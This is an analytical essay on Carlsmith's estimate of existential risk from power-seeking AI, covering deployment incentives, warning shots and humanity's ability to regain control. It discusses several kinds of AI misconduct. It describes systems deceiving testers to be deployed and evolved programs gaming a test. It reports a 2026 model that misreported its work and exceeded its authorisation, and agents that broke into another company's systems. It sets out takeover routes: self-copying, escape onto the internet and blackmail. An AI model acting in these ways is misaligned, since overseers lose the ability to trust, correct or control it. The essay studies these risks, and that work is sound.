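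| How the developers' risks are related | 1 developer | 10 developers | 30 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 40% | 79% |
| Partly shared, as in the example | 5% | 26% | 41% |
| Perfectly correlated | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The 5% is only an illustration, so none of these figures is a forecast. They show why two people who agree about the risk from a typical developer can disagree about the risk for the world as a whole. Someone who expects every company to use the same methods under the same laws should worry much less about the number of developers than someone who expects thirty groups to work independently.

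However, correlation can make failures more widespread. If every developer relies on the same flawed method, a careless release is less likely, but when one happens, all the systems may be unsafe at once. Forecasters of catastrophe therefore need to consider both how likely any failure is and how likely a failure is to be widespread.

The calculation also treats all developers as equally careful, but the leading ones may be less careful, because developers that spend less on safety may be able to increase their systems' capabilities faster. Carlsmith draws an analogy with the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who has most overestimated the value of the prize. Similarly, the first developer to release a risky system may be the one that has most underestimated the danger. But he points out that responsible developers may have more money and talent.

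Eli Lifland, the forecaster among the reviewers, thinks the six-step model leads readers to underweight the number of developers, because they imagine one system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it will disempower humanity. He would rather they asked how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. He thinks this is much harder to achieve, which justifies higher probabilities of catastrophe than people feel comfortable giving. Carlsmith agreed that the report could have emphasized the need for such a state more.

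### Usefulness in testing

The benefits in Carlsmith's model depend on the system being useful. A developer will notice if its system ignores instructions or constantly tries to hack its own reward, and even a reckless company won't gain much by selling it. This rules out a large class of misaligned systems. The remaining ones are more worrying because they work well, and developers are more tempted to deploy a system the better it works.

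Carlsmith illustrates this by imagining that scientists have genetically engineered a species of chimpanzee to be much more intelligent than people. The scientists keep the chimpanzees in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees don't care about helping humans for its own sake, but with the right rewards they can design vaccines, find cures for cancer, invent clean sources of energy and plan military campaigns.

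Then a new pandemic begins, and someone will want to ask the chimpanzees for help because everyone knows they could quickly design a vaccine. Other people will want their help to win an election or make a billion dollars, and those who refuse that help will lose to those who accept it. Even if the chimpanzees cooperate at first, they gain more influence with each new use, and sooner or later some of them would do better by taking power for themselves.

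Ben Garfinkel, one of the reviewers, wrote in his answers to Open Philanthropy that the analogy had helped to shift his view on deployment a bit. The report's discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his views more than any other part. He had already come across many of the other arguments in earlier drafts and in conversation with Carlsmith.

The analogy is useful mainly for thinking about the people involved. Its premise is that the chimpanzees would seize power given the right opportunity, and whether AI systems would do so is one of the main points in dispute. Someone who doubts that AI systems would can still accept that people would find such helpers very hard to refuse.

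Tests may also mislead a developer even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone. The developer can't try every situation the system will meet, especially when the world is changing quickly and nobody understands in detail how the system works. The system may also learn new skills after release. Good behaviour in tests is therefore limited evidence of how the system will behave after release, just as a new employee's good conduct in a junior post is limited evidence of how he would behave in charge of the company.

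### Deception

A system that plans and understands its situation might also behave well in order to be released. Deployment would give it more influence, and so more opportunity to achieve its objectives, whatever they are. Such a system would have a reason to find out what its testers were looking for and provide it. It would also have a reason to appeal to their concern for its welfare, whether or not that concern was justified.

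Suppose that before testing, a developer thinks a system has a 20% chance of being misaligned. The tests pass 95% of safe systems and only 10% of misaligned ones. If the system passes, the developer should lower that probability to about 2.6%. But if a misaligned system can recognise the tests and pass them as often as a safe one, a pass provides no evidence, and the probability should stay at 20%. A developer who wrongly trusts the tests will then underestimate the risk by a factor of about eight.

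Carlsmith gives a crude example from experiments in simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how quickly his digital organisms replicated. His program measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that stopped replicating in the test environment but replicated as usual elsewhere. Ofria then varied the test to make it harder to recognise. The organisms evolved to do the things that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some of them still passed the test.

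Selection against fast replication in the test favoured organisms that replicated slowly there, even if they replicated quickly elsewhere. The experiment shows how testing can produce misleading behaviour even in very simple programs. But because the organisms did not plan their behaviour, it is weak evidence that an AI system would plan to deceive its developers.

Garfinkel doubted that training would lead to anything so extreme. If a developer trained a personal assistant using human feedback and penalised any violence or coercion, he thought the assistant would have to pass through many intermediate stages before it could conquer the world. These would include clumsy attempts at conquest, which people would notice and penalise. Carlsmith replied, on Open Philanthropy's review form, that he was less worried about people rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about them rewarding good behaviour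 that came from bad motives, as when a system behaves well now in order to gain power later. A system that can plan could do this without making clumsy attempts at conquest first.

Garfinkel found his own argument less convincing for systems that plan, because a system might try out bad strategies inside its own model of the world, where people can't see them. Carlsmith conceded that the deceptive system was quite a specific story. It requires a system with objectives that extend far enough into the future for deployment to matter, and developers who fail to catch the deception. Still, he wrote that he would feel a lot better if he knew this kind of deception would never occur. Developers will be looking for it, and other AI systems may help them. But developers who catch weaker systems lying may still miss the lies of systems more sophisticated than the people testing them.

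### Decisions that are not rational

Neel Nanda objected to the assumption that deployers weigh costs and benefits rationally, and wanted more attention to bias. People who have spent years on a project may find reasons to believe it is safe. They may copy what other companies are doing or give too little thought to a kind of disaster that has never happened.

Carlsmith presents the model as a simplification and says that real decision-makers need not calculate anything. Several of these biases fit into it as errors in p or in the value that people put on B and C. Institutions are harder to fit in because the model treats the decision-makers as a single person. In a company, the engineers who doubt a system's safety may have no say in when it goes on sale. The decision then depends on the probability estimated by whoever has the authority to release the system.

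Bias can also work against release, since people can be too frightened of an unfamiliar technology, as Carlsmith suspects some countries were of nuclear power. Nanda's complaint is therefore a reason to be less sure about how developers will behave, but it doesn't by itself show that the risk is higher.

Lifland also pointed out that the model covers only systems that look attractive to deploy, and someone might deploy one that doesn't. Carlsmith agrees and gives unintentional deployment as an example. If powerful AI became cheap enough, a small group with no interest in even basic precautions could also release a system that every large company would reject. Alignment Difficulty might be false in that world, because anyone who tried could easily make a safe system. Such deployments are one reason Carlsmith treats his total as a lower bound.

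### Deployment in two of the six steps

Carlsmith's model splits the decision to deploy across more than one step. One is Alignment Difficulty, which counts only unsafe systems that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy". A system with a known 10% chance of seeking power may look attractive to a company that doesn't have to worry about insurance or a regulator, but unacceptable to one that has to worry about both.

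In an appendix, Carlsmith shortens his argument to three premises, leaving out the step about incentives, and lowers the probability of Alignment Difficulty from 40% to 35%. He reasons that without strong incentives to build APS systems, it is harder for an unsafe one to look attractive. The estimate therefore changes because of the assumption about demand, even though the engineering problem is the same in both versions.

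The phrase also explains much of his doubt about the step. He is fairly confident that it will be very hard to build an APS system that would not seek power under any circumstances. He is much less sure that it will be harder to build one that is safe in the circumstances it will actually meet than to build an unsafe one that people still want. Tests should reveal many problems, and regulation and liability should discourage developers from deploying systems whose safety is in doubt. But developers may overestimate their ability to control a very profitable system, or release it knowing the risk.

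Garfinkel put the probability of Alignment Difficulty at only 15%, mostly for engineering reasons, which he explained to Open Philanthropy by comparing planes with trousers. It is hard to build a plane that won't crash. Someone could make trousers that explode by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers would do this by accident. Garfinkel thought it was still an open question whether a useful AI that doesn't kill everyone is more like a safe plane or trousers that don't explode. Carlsmith liked the example but thought that seeking power would come naturally to a system that plans and understands its situation. He wrote that "things are really looking up" if it doesn't.

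High-Impact Failures covers the rest of the deployment question. Carlsmith gives 65% on the assumption that unsafe systems are already tempting to deploy, and he expects the less responsible developers to use them, which would pressure others to follow. He attributes the remaining 35% to early warnings that people may heed, limits on what the systems can do, and everyone's strong incentives to avoid a mistake on that scale.

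Those incentives appear in both steps, so a forecaster could easily count them twice. Suppose a forecaster would give Alignment Difficulty 50% and High-Impact Failures 80% if developers took no care at all, for a combined probability of 40%, and thinks that care reduces the danger by a quarter. The combined probability should then be 30%. If the forecaster reduces each step by a quarter, because care seems relevant to both, the result is 22.5%. By the time of High-Impact Failures, the developers' caution has already failed to make unsafe systems unattractive, so the estimate for that step should count only the caution that remains.

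The split also makes it harder to compare the reviewers' answers one step at a time. David Wallace gives 30% to Alignment Difficulty and 95% to High-Impact Failures, while Carlsmith gives 40% and 65%, but the products are close, at about 29% and 26%. Garfinkel (15% and 50%) and the anonymous software engineer (80% and 10%) differ widely on each step, yet both products are about 8%. Such differences may come partly from real disagreement about engineering and partly from where each person chose to put the same doubts about deployment.

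### Release decisions in 2026

Three decisions by AI companies in 2026 give some evidence of how developers behave when safety conflicts with other aims. They concern existing systems, and the companies don't use Carlsmith's definition of an APS system, so the decisions are better evidence about developers than about the technology.

In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. In terms of Carlsmith's model, Anthropic was openly treating a rival's progress as a disadvantage of waiting. One safety argument for this is that a careful company that stops alone may leave development to less careful ones, but every company can make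 that argument about its rivals. The new policy is good evidence that competition can weaken a voluntary promise, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would release a system it believed would seek power, partly because the pledge covered development as well as release.

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September, having classed it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026), the company planned to restrict the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The comparison with planes leaves out this kind of partial release, in which a developer withholds the most dangerous functions and can often keep most of the profit. Such limits work best against people who would misuse the model. They would do less to contain an APS system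 with bad objectives of its own, which could seek power through whatever functions the developer had left available.

Later that month OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what people had authorised, without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off and that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

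This is the best evidence of the three for the objection with which Carlsmith began. OpenAI found signs of misalignment and gave up a planned launch. It did so despite direct competition, since Anthropic released a new model on the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI also withheld its own model even though it was more useful in at least one respect, being less prone to what the company calls laziness.

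However, the decision may have been less of a sacrifice than it looks. A model that misreports its own work is a worse product, so the decision was partly in OpenAI's commercial interest. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Its agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI intends to keep the underlying model and train it further for future versions, which makes the decision closer to a delay than a rejection. A company under less public scrutiny, or with a more reliable model, might have gone ahead with the release.

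GPT-6.1 Astra also failed its tests, whereas the system that worries Carlsmith most would pass them. Outsiders can't tell how often a developer has released a model with a serious fault that its tests missed, at least until the fault causes trouble. A forecaster can reasonably take the shelving as a sign that OpenAI will hold back a model when it sees clear evidence of deception, and lower the probability that it would release such a model. But the probability that it would release a misaligned system that passed its tests should hardly change.

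## Whether early warnings change what developers and governments do

Carlsmith expects people to see weaker AI systems seek power, probably many times, before misaligned systems do more than $1 trillion of damage. The probability of High-Impact Failures therefore depends heavily on how people respond to these warning shots. If they respond well, damage on that scale probably won't happen. Carlsmith's estimate of 65% reflects his doubt that they will do enough.

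Carlsmith expects warnings because weak systems make mistakes. A system that doesn't understand its overseers well is more likely to misbehave where they can see it, and they can stop it more easily. His examples include systems that lie to people, break out of a contained environment, gain access to resources without permission or tamper with their reward signal. A warning shot need not hurt anyone, and he would count misbehaviour that developers may provoke in a setting they are sure they can control. He excludes some errors, such as GPT-3 giving false information, because the behaviour that worries him most requires a system that can tell a test from real use.

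A warning that comes ten years before AI systems can do a trillion dollars of damage gives governments time to pass laws and researchers time to try several methods, while one that comes six months before leaves time for much less. Some responses are quick, and Garfinkel pointed out to Carlsmith that a company can decide to recall a product without much delay. But a recall removes only one system, and other developers may still be using the method that produced it.

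### Why people might see a warning and still fail

Garfinkel argued for optimism in 2020, in remarks that Carlsmith quotes. He said that if AI improves gradually and misalignment is a real problem, people should notice it well before the situation is out of control. They would have time to work on solutions, and presumably they wouldn't keep building systems that failed in horrible and confusing ways. He added that there were no examples of such failures yet.

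Carlsmith thinks this is too optimistic, even if progress is gradual. People who recognise a problem may not know how to solve it, and they may mistake a patch for a solution. If developers penalise a system whenever they catch it lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they can catch. Suppose a system tells 100 lies during a trial and the testers catch 60. Further training might remove only those 60, so the testers would find no lies even though 40 remained. The training might also give the system information about which lies its developers can detect. Garfinkel, summarising this part of the argument for Open Philanthropy, noted that developers could fix the failures they had seen without doing much to prevent failures in the next generation of systems.

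More capable systems may also give fewer warnings, even if they are no safer. As systems get better at predicting which attempts to gain power people would notice and stop, they should make fewer failed attempts. Developers might conclude that they had solved the problem, or that earlier systems had misbehaved only because they weren't intelligent enough. Carlsmith thinks the period of obvious misbehaviour could be very short. A system that understands why power would be useful may soon understand why it would need to avoid detection, since both require similar knowledge of the world. There might then be few clear warnings even if AI as a whole improved slowly.

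*Will there be warning shots?*, from the companion website to a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that an AI capable of becoming superintelligent and killing everyone wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that gave people a last chance to shut it down. It adds that a disaster clear enough to be a warning would almost certainly come from a much less intelligent system, so it probably wouldn't implicate superintelligence. The site recommends acting on the warnings that already exist instead of waiting for one that convinces everybody.

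This argument works best for systems that hardly ever make mistakes. But Carlsmith points out that a system can be better than humans and still be far from arbitrarily capable. Such a system could misjudge its chances, try to gain power and fail.

Even developers who understand a warning may carry on, for the same reasons they might release a risky system in the first place. Carlsmith finds it plausible that nearly all reasonably cautious developers will eventually know that some highly capable systems would seek power in realistic circumstances, and that people will use these systems anyway. Making a system safer may cost money or reduce its capabilities, which researchers call an alignment tax. A company that accepts this tax after a warning will fall behind its rivals unless they accept it too.

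### Climate change and nuclear accidents

Climate change is Carlsmith's main example of a warning that people didn't act on adequately. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. It began to get attention at the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. The problem was still getting worse when Carlsmith wrote his report more than thirty years later. Many different actors contributed to it, some denied clear evidence, and those doing the harm often had little incentive to stop.

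He accepts that the comparison is imperfect, and thanks Garfinkel and Holden Karnofsky, a colleague, for suggesting differences. The harm from AI could be more immediate and direct. It could also be easier to tell who was responsible, since investigators may be able to trace a theft to one company's AI system but can't trace a flood to one power station's emissions. The anonymous software engineer's objection that far fewer actors will be able to build APS systems is also relevant, because fewer of them would have to agree on a response.

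These are good reasons to expect a faster response to a visible accident, but weaker reasons to expect one when a system hides what it is doing or when many systems each contribute a little to the same harm.

Nuclear power is a more hopeful comparison. Carlsmith, in his replies to Soares (2021) in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, pointed to the public reactions to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Both did far less damage than Covid-19, yet they helped turn people against an entire technology. He suggested that some kinds of incompetence might even reduce the risk from AI, because people are often suspicious of technologies that seem new, frightening or ethically strange, and may react very strongly to small incidents, as they have to accidents with self-driving cars.

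The size of a disaster is therefore a poor guide to how people will respond. A sudden accident with an obvious cause can change policy more than decades of evidence about a slow, widely shared harm. AI could produce either kind of warning. A forecaster who expects something like Three Mile Island should give High-Impact Failures a lower probability than one who expects a long series of ambiguous incidents.

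### Did governments waste the warning from Covid-19?

Soares described Covid-19 as a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics and predicted that governments would squander it. His test was whether they would end gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. He considered the benefits of this research very dubious and thought only a handful of academics were defending it. If governments couldn't stop it after a pandemic, he saw little hope that they would restrain AI, which has visible benefits and the support of enormous businesses.

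Carlsmith found the example of gain-of-function research fairly compelling, but it is an imperfect test because nobody has established that the research caused the pandemic. Officials who wanted to ban it had to argue from a possible danger or a disputed explanation. The cause of an AI disaster might be much clearer, which would make it harder for the industry to deny responsibility.

*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) used the Covid-19 pandemic to argue against relying on governments to handle the risks from AI. One reader objected that nobody in the discussion had listed the campaigns that had supposedly failed. The only policy work after Covid-19 that this reader knew of was in the United Kingdom, and it seemed to have been very successful. If hardly anyone seriously tried to get gain-of-function research banned, the lack of a ban is weak evidence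 of what governments would do under pressure.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the more pessimistic reviewers, said he had heard only one viable reply to Soares. The reply is that a government can be competent at one task and incompetent at another, even when the first is harder, so its record on pandemics still leaves some hope that it will behave sensibly about AI. He tentatively put the chance of that at about 10%.

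Preparation may greatly affect how governments respond to a warning. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists an available response among its criteria for whether a warning will lead to new policy. Officials in a crisis often choose measures that are already prepared and look easy. The outcome depends partly on whether someone has drafted a credible policy, whether it has well-placed advocates and whether governments have already tried milder measures without success. The same incident could therefore lead to a serious law in one year and a weak one in another.

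A clear demonstration of the danger might also persuade some of the people who now doubt it. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people concerned about AI and sceptics which questions would do most to change their minds. Demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI ranked among the top subjects for the sceptics, which is some evidence that a warning would influence them. But sceptics who change their minds would still have to persuade companies or governments to accept the drawbacks of acting.

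### Disasters large enough to change everything

Soares uses "warning shot" for much larger events than Carlsmith usually does. He includes disasters that cost a trillion dollars or more but that humanity survives. In the six-step model, such a disaster would mean that High-Impact Failures had already come true, but it could still warn people in time to prevent Disempowerment.

Soares doesn't expect many disasters of this kind, because he thinks only a narrow range of capability would let a system do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone. A small improvement in the quality of thought can make a very large difference to what it achieves. In his example, a million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless for some task, while a million hours by fourteen-year-olds might not be. If developers made slow progress for years and then crossed the important threshold in a weekend,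 the first very large failure might kill everyone. His quick estimate of the probability of High-Impact Failures was 95%.

Carlsmith described a disaster that he thought would change people's behaviour. In his scenario, a rogue AI crashes the financial system, tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon, and kills 50 million people before others stop it by an extreme measure such as turning off the entire internet. He could readily imagine bans on research afterwards, and even countries threatening to bomb others that build large enough computing clusters. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but thought that only a narrow range of AI capability would produce such a disaster, and that an AI was unlikely to fall within it.

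Soares and Carlsmith disagree more about what people would do after a smaller warning. Soares imagines developers finding that a system is drawing up plans to kill all humans, then retraining it until it no longer seems to do so, despite warnings that they have removed only the appearance of the problem. Carlsmith expects much more alarm if the head of an AI company sees such a plan. He is less sure what would happen after less blatant signs of bad intentions.

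How narrow the band is depends on how suddenly capabilities improve. Carlsmith gives the example of aeroplanes, which at first flew only a few hundred feet and took years to cross the Atlantic. He expects developers to have years of experience with systems advanced enough to teach them about the real problem, to learn from limited deployments, and to withdraw systems that cause trouble. If he is right, there is time for failures of many sizes. Even if Soares is right about trillion-dollar disasters, weaker systems could still lie or gain unauthorised access to a computer. Soares's argument is therefore more about whether humanity could recover from a very large failure than about whether it would get any warning first.

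### Why the reviewers' numbers differ

The software engineer gave High-Impact Failures 10%, the lowest figure from any reviewer, and expected warning shots and feedback loops to prevent failures on that scale. In such a loop, an incident leads to a recall, a new law or a better safety standard, which makes the next incident less likely or less serious. The engineer also thought that developers might need better control over AI systems' decisions to make the systems any more capable. If so, companies would have to solve part of the safety problem to keep improving their products.

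The same reviewer gave 90% to Disempowerment. The two figures are consistent if early correction is the main defence. A trillion-dollar failure would show that the warnings and feedback loops had not worked, which would leave much less reason to expect them to work later.

Christian Tarsney, who gave 40%, was somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith about avoiding high-impact failures. Kokotajlo gave 90%. He thought that much of the optimism about AI depended on warning shots, that suitable ones might not arrive for many reasons, and that civilisation would probably respond inadequately even if they did. His median date for APS systems was 2030, which left little time to learn from early failures.

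The anonymous computer scientist gave a figure above 80% but suggested that warnings might come from human misuse of AI. A government responding to criminals' use of AI might set up inspections or reporting rules that would also help with misaligned systems. Or it might focus on limiting who could use AI, which would do little about a system with bad objectives of its own.

Garfinkel gave this step 50%, but told Open Philanthropy that he found it hard to judge separately from Disempowerment. He didn't know what a trillion dollars of damage would look like. It could be a financial crash, a pandemic, the destruction of infrastructure or a policy that slowed economic growth. These would frighten people to very different degrees, and the last might not look like an AI failure at all. Carlsmith agreed that the step was ambiguous. He added that AI systems could conceivably outgrow human institutions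 without causing "damage", for example by building a separate economy that did very well. In that case, the size of the losses would give people no warning.

The gap between the superforecasters' 25% and Carlsmith's 65% is much smaller once the earlier steps are included, because the panel gave higher figures for the first three. According to *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the panel's medians imply about a 10% chance that misaligned systems will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Carlsmith's figures imply about 14%. Carlsmith suspects that much of the disagreement is about how to weigh the considerations, which is hard to settle by argument and may be where good forecasters have their greatest advantage.

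### Warnings as a separate variable

Neel Nanda, who gave 63%, thought Carlsmith should treat warning shots as an explicit variable. A forecaster can do this by splitting High-Impact Failures into cases with and without a warning. Let W mean that people receive a clear warning in time to act on it, and F mean that High-Impact Failures comes true. With every probability conditional on the first three steps:

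P(F) = P(W) × P(F | W) + P(not W) × P(F | not W)

Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance of a warning, and that failure follows in 60% of cases with a warning and 85% of cases without one. The overall chance of failure is then 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.48 + 0.17 = 0.65, or 65%.

To reach the superforecasters' 25% without changing the other two inputs, a forecaster would have to lower the chance of failure after a warning from 60% to 10%. That would mean assuming that people prevent a trillion-dollar failure in nine out of ten cases where they receive a clear warning. To reach Tarsney's 40%, the forecaster would have to lower the chance to about 29%.

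These inputs cannot produce the software engineer's 10%, because the worlds without a warning contribute 17% on their own. Someone who agreed with the engineer would have to think that a warning was more likely, or that systems were less dangerous without one. If the chance of a warning were 95%, for example, the chance of failure after a warning would have to be about 6%. Kokotajlo's 90% requires changes in the other direction, such as a 50% chance of a warning, an 85% chance of failure after one and a 95% chance of failure without one.

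The table shows how the total changes when the chance of failure without a warning stays at 85%. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Chance of a clear warning | Failure after a warning: 10% | Failure after a warning: 30% | Failure after a warning: 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 58% | 73% |
| 80% | 25% | 41% | 65% |
| 95% | 14% | 33% | 61% |

Raising the chance of a warning from 50% to 95% lowers the total by about 34 percentage points if people respond well, but by only about 11 points if they respond badly (the right-hand column). Efforts to detect misbehaviour early are therefore worth much more when companies and governments have decided what they will do about it.

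The 25-point difference between 60% and 85% in the example is not necessarily the benefit of the warning itself, because worlds with a warning may differ from worlds without one in other ways. Warnings may be more common where systems are especially badly misaligned, which would make later failure more likely, or where systems are too weak to conceal their behaviour, which would make it less likely. A forecaster who imagines adding a warning to an average world will miss both effects.

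### Warnings and responses in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, developers had seen behaviour much like Carlsmith's examples, both in that summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents and in the internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra. Whether this behaviour was misaligned power-seeking is less clear, because an agent may exceed its authority to finish a task without trying to gain lasting influence. But it is the kind of evidence Carlsmith thought should worry people, and it appeared when the damage was still far below a trillion dollars.

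On a hopeful reading, institutions reacted quickly. Within months of the break-in, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Florida's attorney general had gone to court to demand outside safety checks on the company's new models. Unlike with climate change, nobody had to wait decades for a scientific consensus. It was also easy to tell whose agents were responsible.

The less hopeful reading is that companies react briefly and then carry on as before. OpenAI intended to train the same underlying model further, which could correct its objectives or only remove the behaviour that testers had noticed. The Florida case targeted one developer, so it would not directly restrict that developer's rivals. Anthropic weakened its pause pledge before the break-in, but that decision also suggests that a company may drop a precaution when keeping it becomes expensive.

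GPT-6.1 Astra behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor, so there was no sign yet that newer models were giving fewer warnings. Carlsmith's prediction of fewer warnings applies to systems that are good at judging what people will detect, so this result doesn't refute it.

These events are better evidence that warnings will come than that people will respond adequately. Someone starting with the illustrative inputs might reasonably raise the chance of a warning from 80% to 95%. If the chance of failure after a warning stayed at 60%, the probability of High-Impact Failures would fall only from 65% to 61%. Justifying a larger reduction would require evidence that precautions last after public attention moves on and also bind developers who weren't involved in the incident.

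## Whether humanity can regain control after a large failure

Carlsmith gave a 40% probability to Disempowerment, in which nearly all of humanity permanently loses power, given that misaligned AI systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage. Estimates from the named reviewers who answered the question ranged from 0.5% to 95%, and the superforecasters' median was 5%.

A trillion dollars of damage is far less than the loss of everything. It is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, somewhat more than the $770 billion that Carlsmith cites for the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and a sixteenth of what Covid-19 cost the United States. The trillion is a combined total, so AI systems could reach it through fifty separate incidents costing a little over $20 billion each.

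Nobody lost control of the world in any of those disasters, but none of them involved an opponent that was trying to gain power.

### What a system would need to take power

Carlsmith thinks a system that seeks power is far from guaranteed to get it. A system can outperform the best individual workers and still be less capable than a large organisation with good technology, including AI of its own. It may try to improve itself, but if training it took an enormous amount of computing power, the next improvement may take even more. Chip factories take time to build, and some scientific work needs laboratories and physical experiments, which are hard to hide. Skill at hacking helps only if it exceeds the defences of the time, which may be much better than today's.

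A system could get around some of these limits by paying people, making them promises, persuading them that its cause is just, or blackmailing them. It might also gain a lot of influence peacefully, by selling goods and services. If factories, vehicles and weapons are already automated, it will need less human help.

In an open conflict, AI systems and humans would each have some advantages. AI systems could make back-up copies of themselves, and biological weapons wouldn't harm them. They might have no "return address" for a country to threaten with retaliation, which would weaken the kind of deterrence that nuclear powers rely on. One human advantage is that most of the world's infrastructure is designed for people.

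Humanity as a whole could lose its influence to many AI systems that compete with one another, even if no single system rules the world. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have very little say in what happens to them although no single person or institution rules the world today. He thinks the human position would be tenuous if nearly all the most capable systems were seeking power in misaligned ways and also controlled most scientific and economic growth.

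### How correction works and how it can fail

Correction can be very easy. If a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, it can shut the system down. It is much harder to remove a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

Carlsmith finds it plausible that people will contain a series of increasingly serious failures, in which AI systems steal money, take over infrastructure or manipulate large numbers of people. Each failure could also prompt the same kinds of correction as an early warning, including recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. Defenders would have AI too, including specialised systems for detecting intrusions and perhaps some capable agents that do what people want.

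Responding to a failure takes time. If governments need two years to agree on a rule and put it into effect, and developers release a new generation of systems every six months, the rule will first apply to systems four generations more advanced than the ones that prompted it. Carlsmith thinks rapid growth in capabilities is an important reason correction might fail, particularly if AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Rapid growth also makes a short lead more valuable, since a developer or rogue system that is a few months ahead may be far more capable than its rivals. But Carlsmith doesn't assume that growth will be sudden, and he thinks correction can fail even if it isn't.

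The alignment tax is another danger, for defenders as well as for profit-seeking companies. If people trust only their weaker systems, they must either use those systems against stronger ones they don't trust or risk relying on systems that may also seek power.

A third danger is that people don't notice the failure. A misaligned system with long-term objectives may behave well for years after deployment because it expects people to stop it if it doesn't. That can change when other systems cause a crisis that disrupts governments and companies. The crisis might give systems that had seemed reliable their first good opportunity to seek power, just when people most need their help.

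People might also be unable to remove a system without doing something drastic, such as destroying every computer. Carlsmith considers whether they might then make a deal with it or confine it to a limited domain. Humanity would not count as disempowered as long as people kept a real share of power. But he calls this situation dire and doubts that it would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power and, while it remained, opportunities to do so.

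### Whether existing checks would hold

Leopold Aschenbrenner put Disempowerment at 20%. He told Open Philanthropy that correction would be much easier than Carlsmith assumed unless AI capabilities jumped suddenly or many systems deceived people for years in the same way. He saw human society as a collection of badly behaved individuals, companies and countries that keep one another in check. He wrote that China has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and is probably power-seeking, but hasn't taken over the world. In his view, Amazon is also powerful and not very aligned with humanity's goals, but laws and markets more or less keep it useful.

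Carlsmith replied that competition among AI systems protects people only if people can still compete. He imagined a world of very powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. The systems might be too evenly matched for one to dominate, but humans would still have lost control if no human institution could compete with any of them. China and Amazon are weak precedents for such systems because both are made up of people and depend on their work.

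Carlsmith saw two ways people might stay competitive. They might learn to build APS systems that are both safe and as capable as the dangerous ones, or they might make up for lacking such systems with other advantages, such as specialised AI, good cybersecurity, control over computing power and existing armies. He thought the second would probably be a temporary fix if it worked at all, because the most advanced systems would keep improving. He suspected that he and Aschenbrenner disagreed mostly about how much these other advantages were worth.

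Aschenbrenner was particularly hopeful about controlling computing power. If a rogue system caused havoc, the US Navy could stop chip shipments, and missiles could destroy the system's data centres. This would be a good plan against a system that needed a large, identifiable data centre. But Carlsmith pointed out that training takes much more computing power than running a finished system, so a trained system might be dangerous with only a small part of the world's supply. It might buy or steal what it needed, or work inside a company that the government didn't want to bomb. Officials would also have to be confident enough of the danger to act.

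The two men also disagreed about whether people could set AI systems against each other. Aschenbrenner thought this would be fairly easy, even if alignment was hard. The American and Chinese militaries would each have very strong reasons to make sure that their AI defended them against the other's, so he found it implausible that all the systems would fail together. Carlsmith answered that if nobody knows how to build a safe APS system, everyone who builds one will build an unsafe one, so the systems could all fail without working together. An army that wants its AI to win would also have an incentive to give it more resources and freedom, which would be a bad idea if the AI might seek power for itself.

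Aschenbrenner took long-term deception more seriously as a threat. If people gradually gave apparently harmless systems control of their armies and the systems revealed their real aims ten years later, people would be in serious trouble. But he doubted that so many systems could pass extensive tests and then keep up the deception for years without one giving the others away. Carlsmith imagined a messier process, in which systems take much of their power without permission. One might escape onto the internet and quietly make money, while another persuades a company to do what it wants. People might never fully correct such failures, which would join the world's other ongoing problems.

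Carlsmith's reply is a good answer to the idea that people must hand over all the power voluntarily. It is less convincing about how many scattered failures add up to a permanent loss of control, since people live with organised crime and hostile governments without losing control of everything. Carlsmith took some comfort from a slower process with many systems, where he expected complicated trade and bargaining between people and AI rather than a single group of AI systems united against humanity.

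Aschenbrenner dated his views to about July 2021, and he may not hold all of them now. In *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series, he argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that automated AI research could then lead to very rapid progress. This is close to the sudden jump he had treated as an exception to his optimism about correction. He still thought people could work out how to control systems smarter than themselves, but he gave no new figure for Disempowerment.

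### The other reviewers' answers

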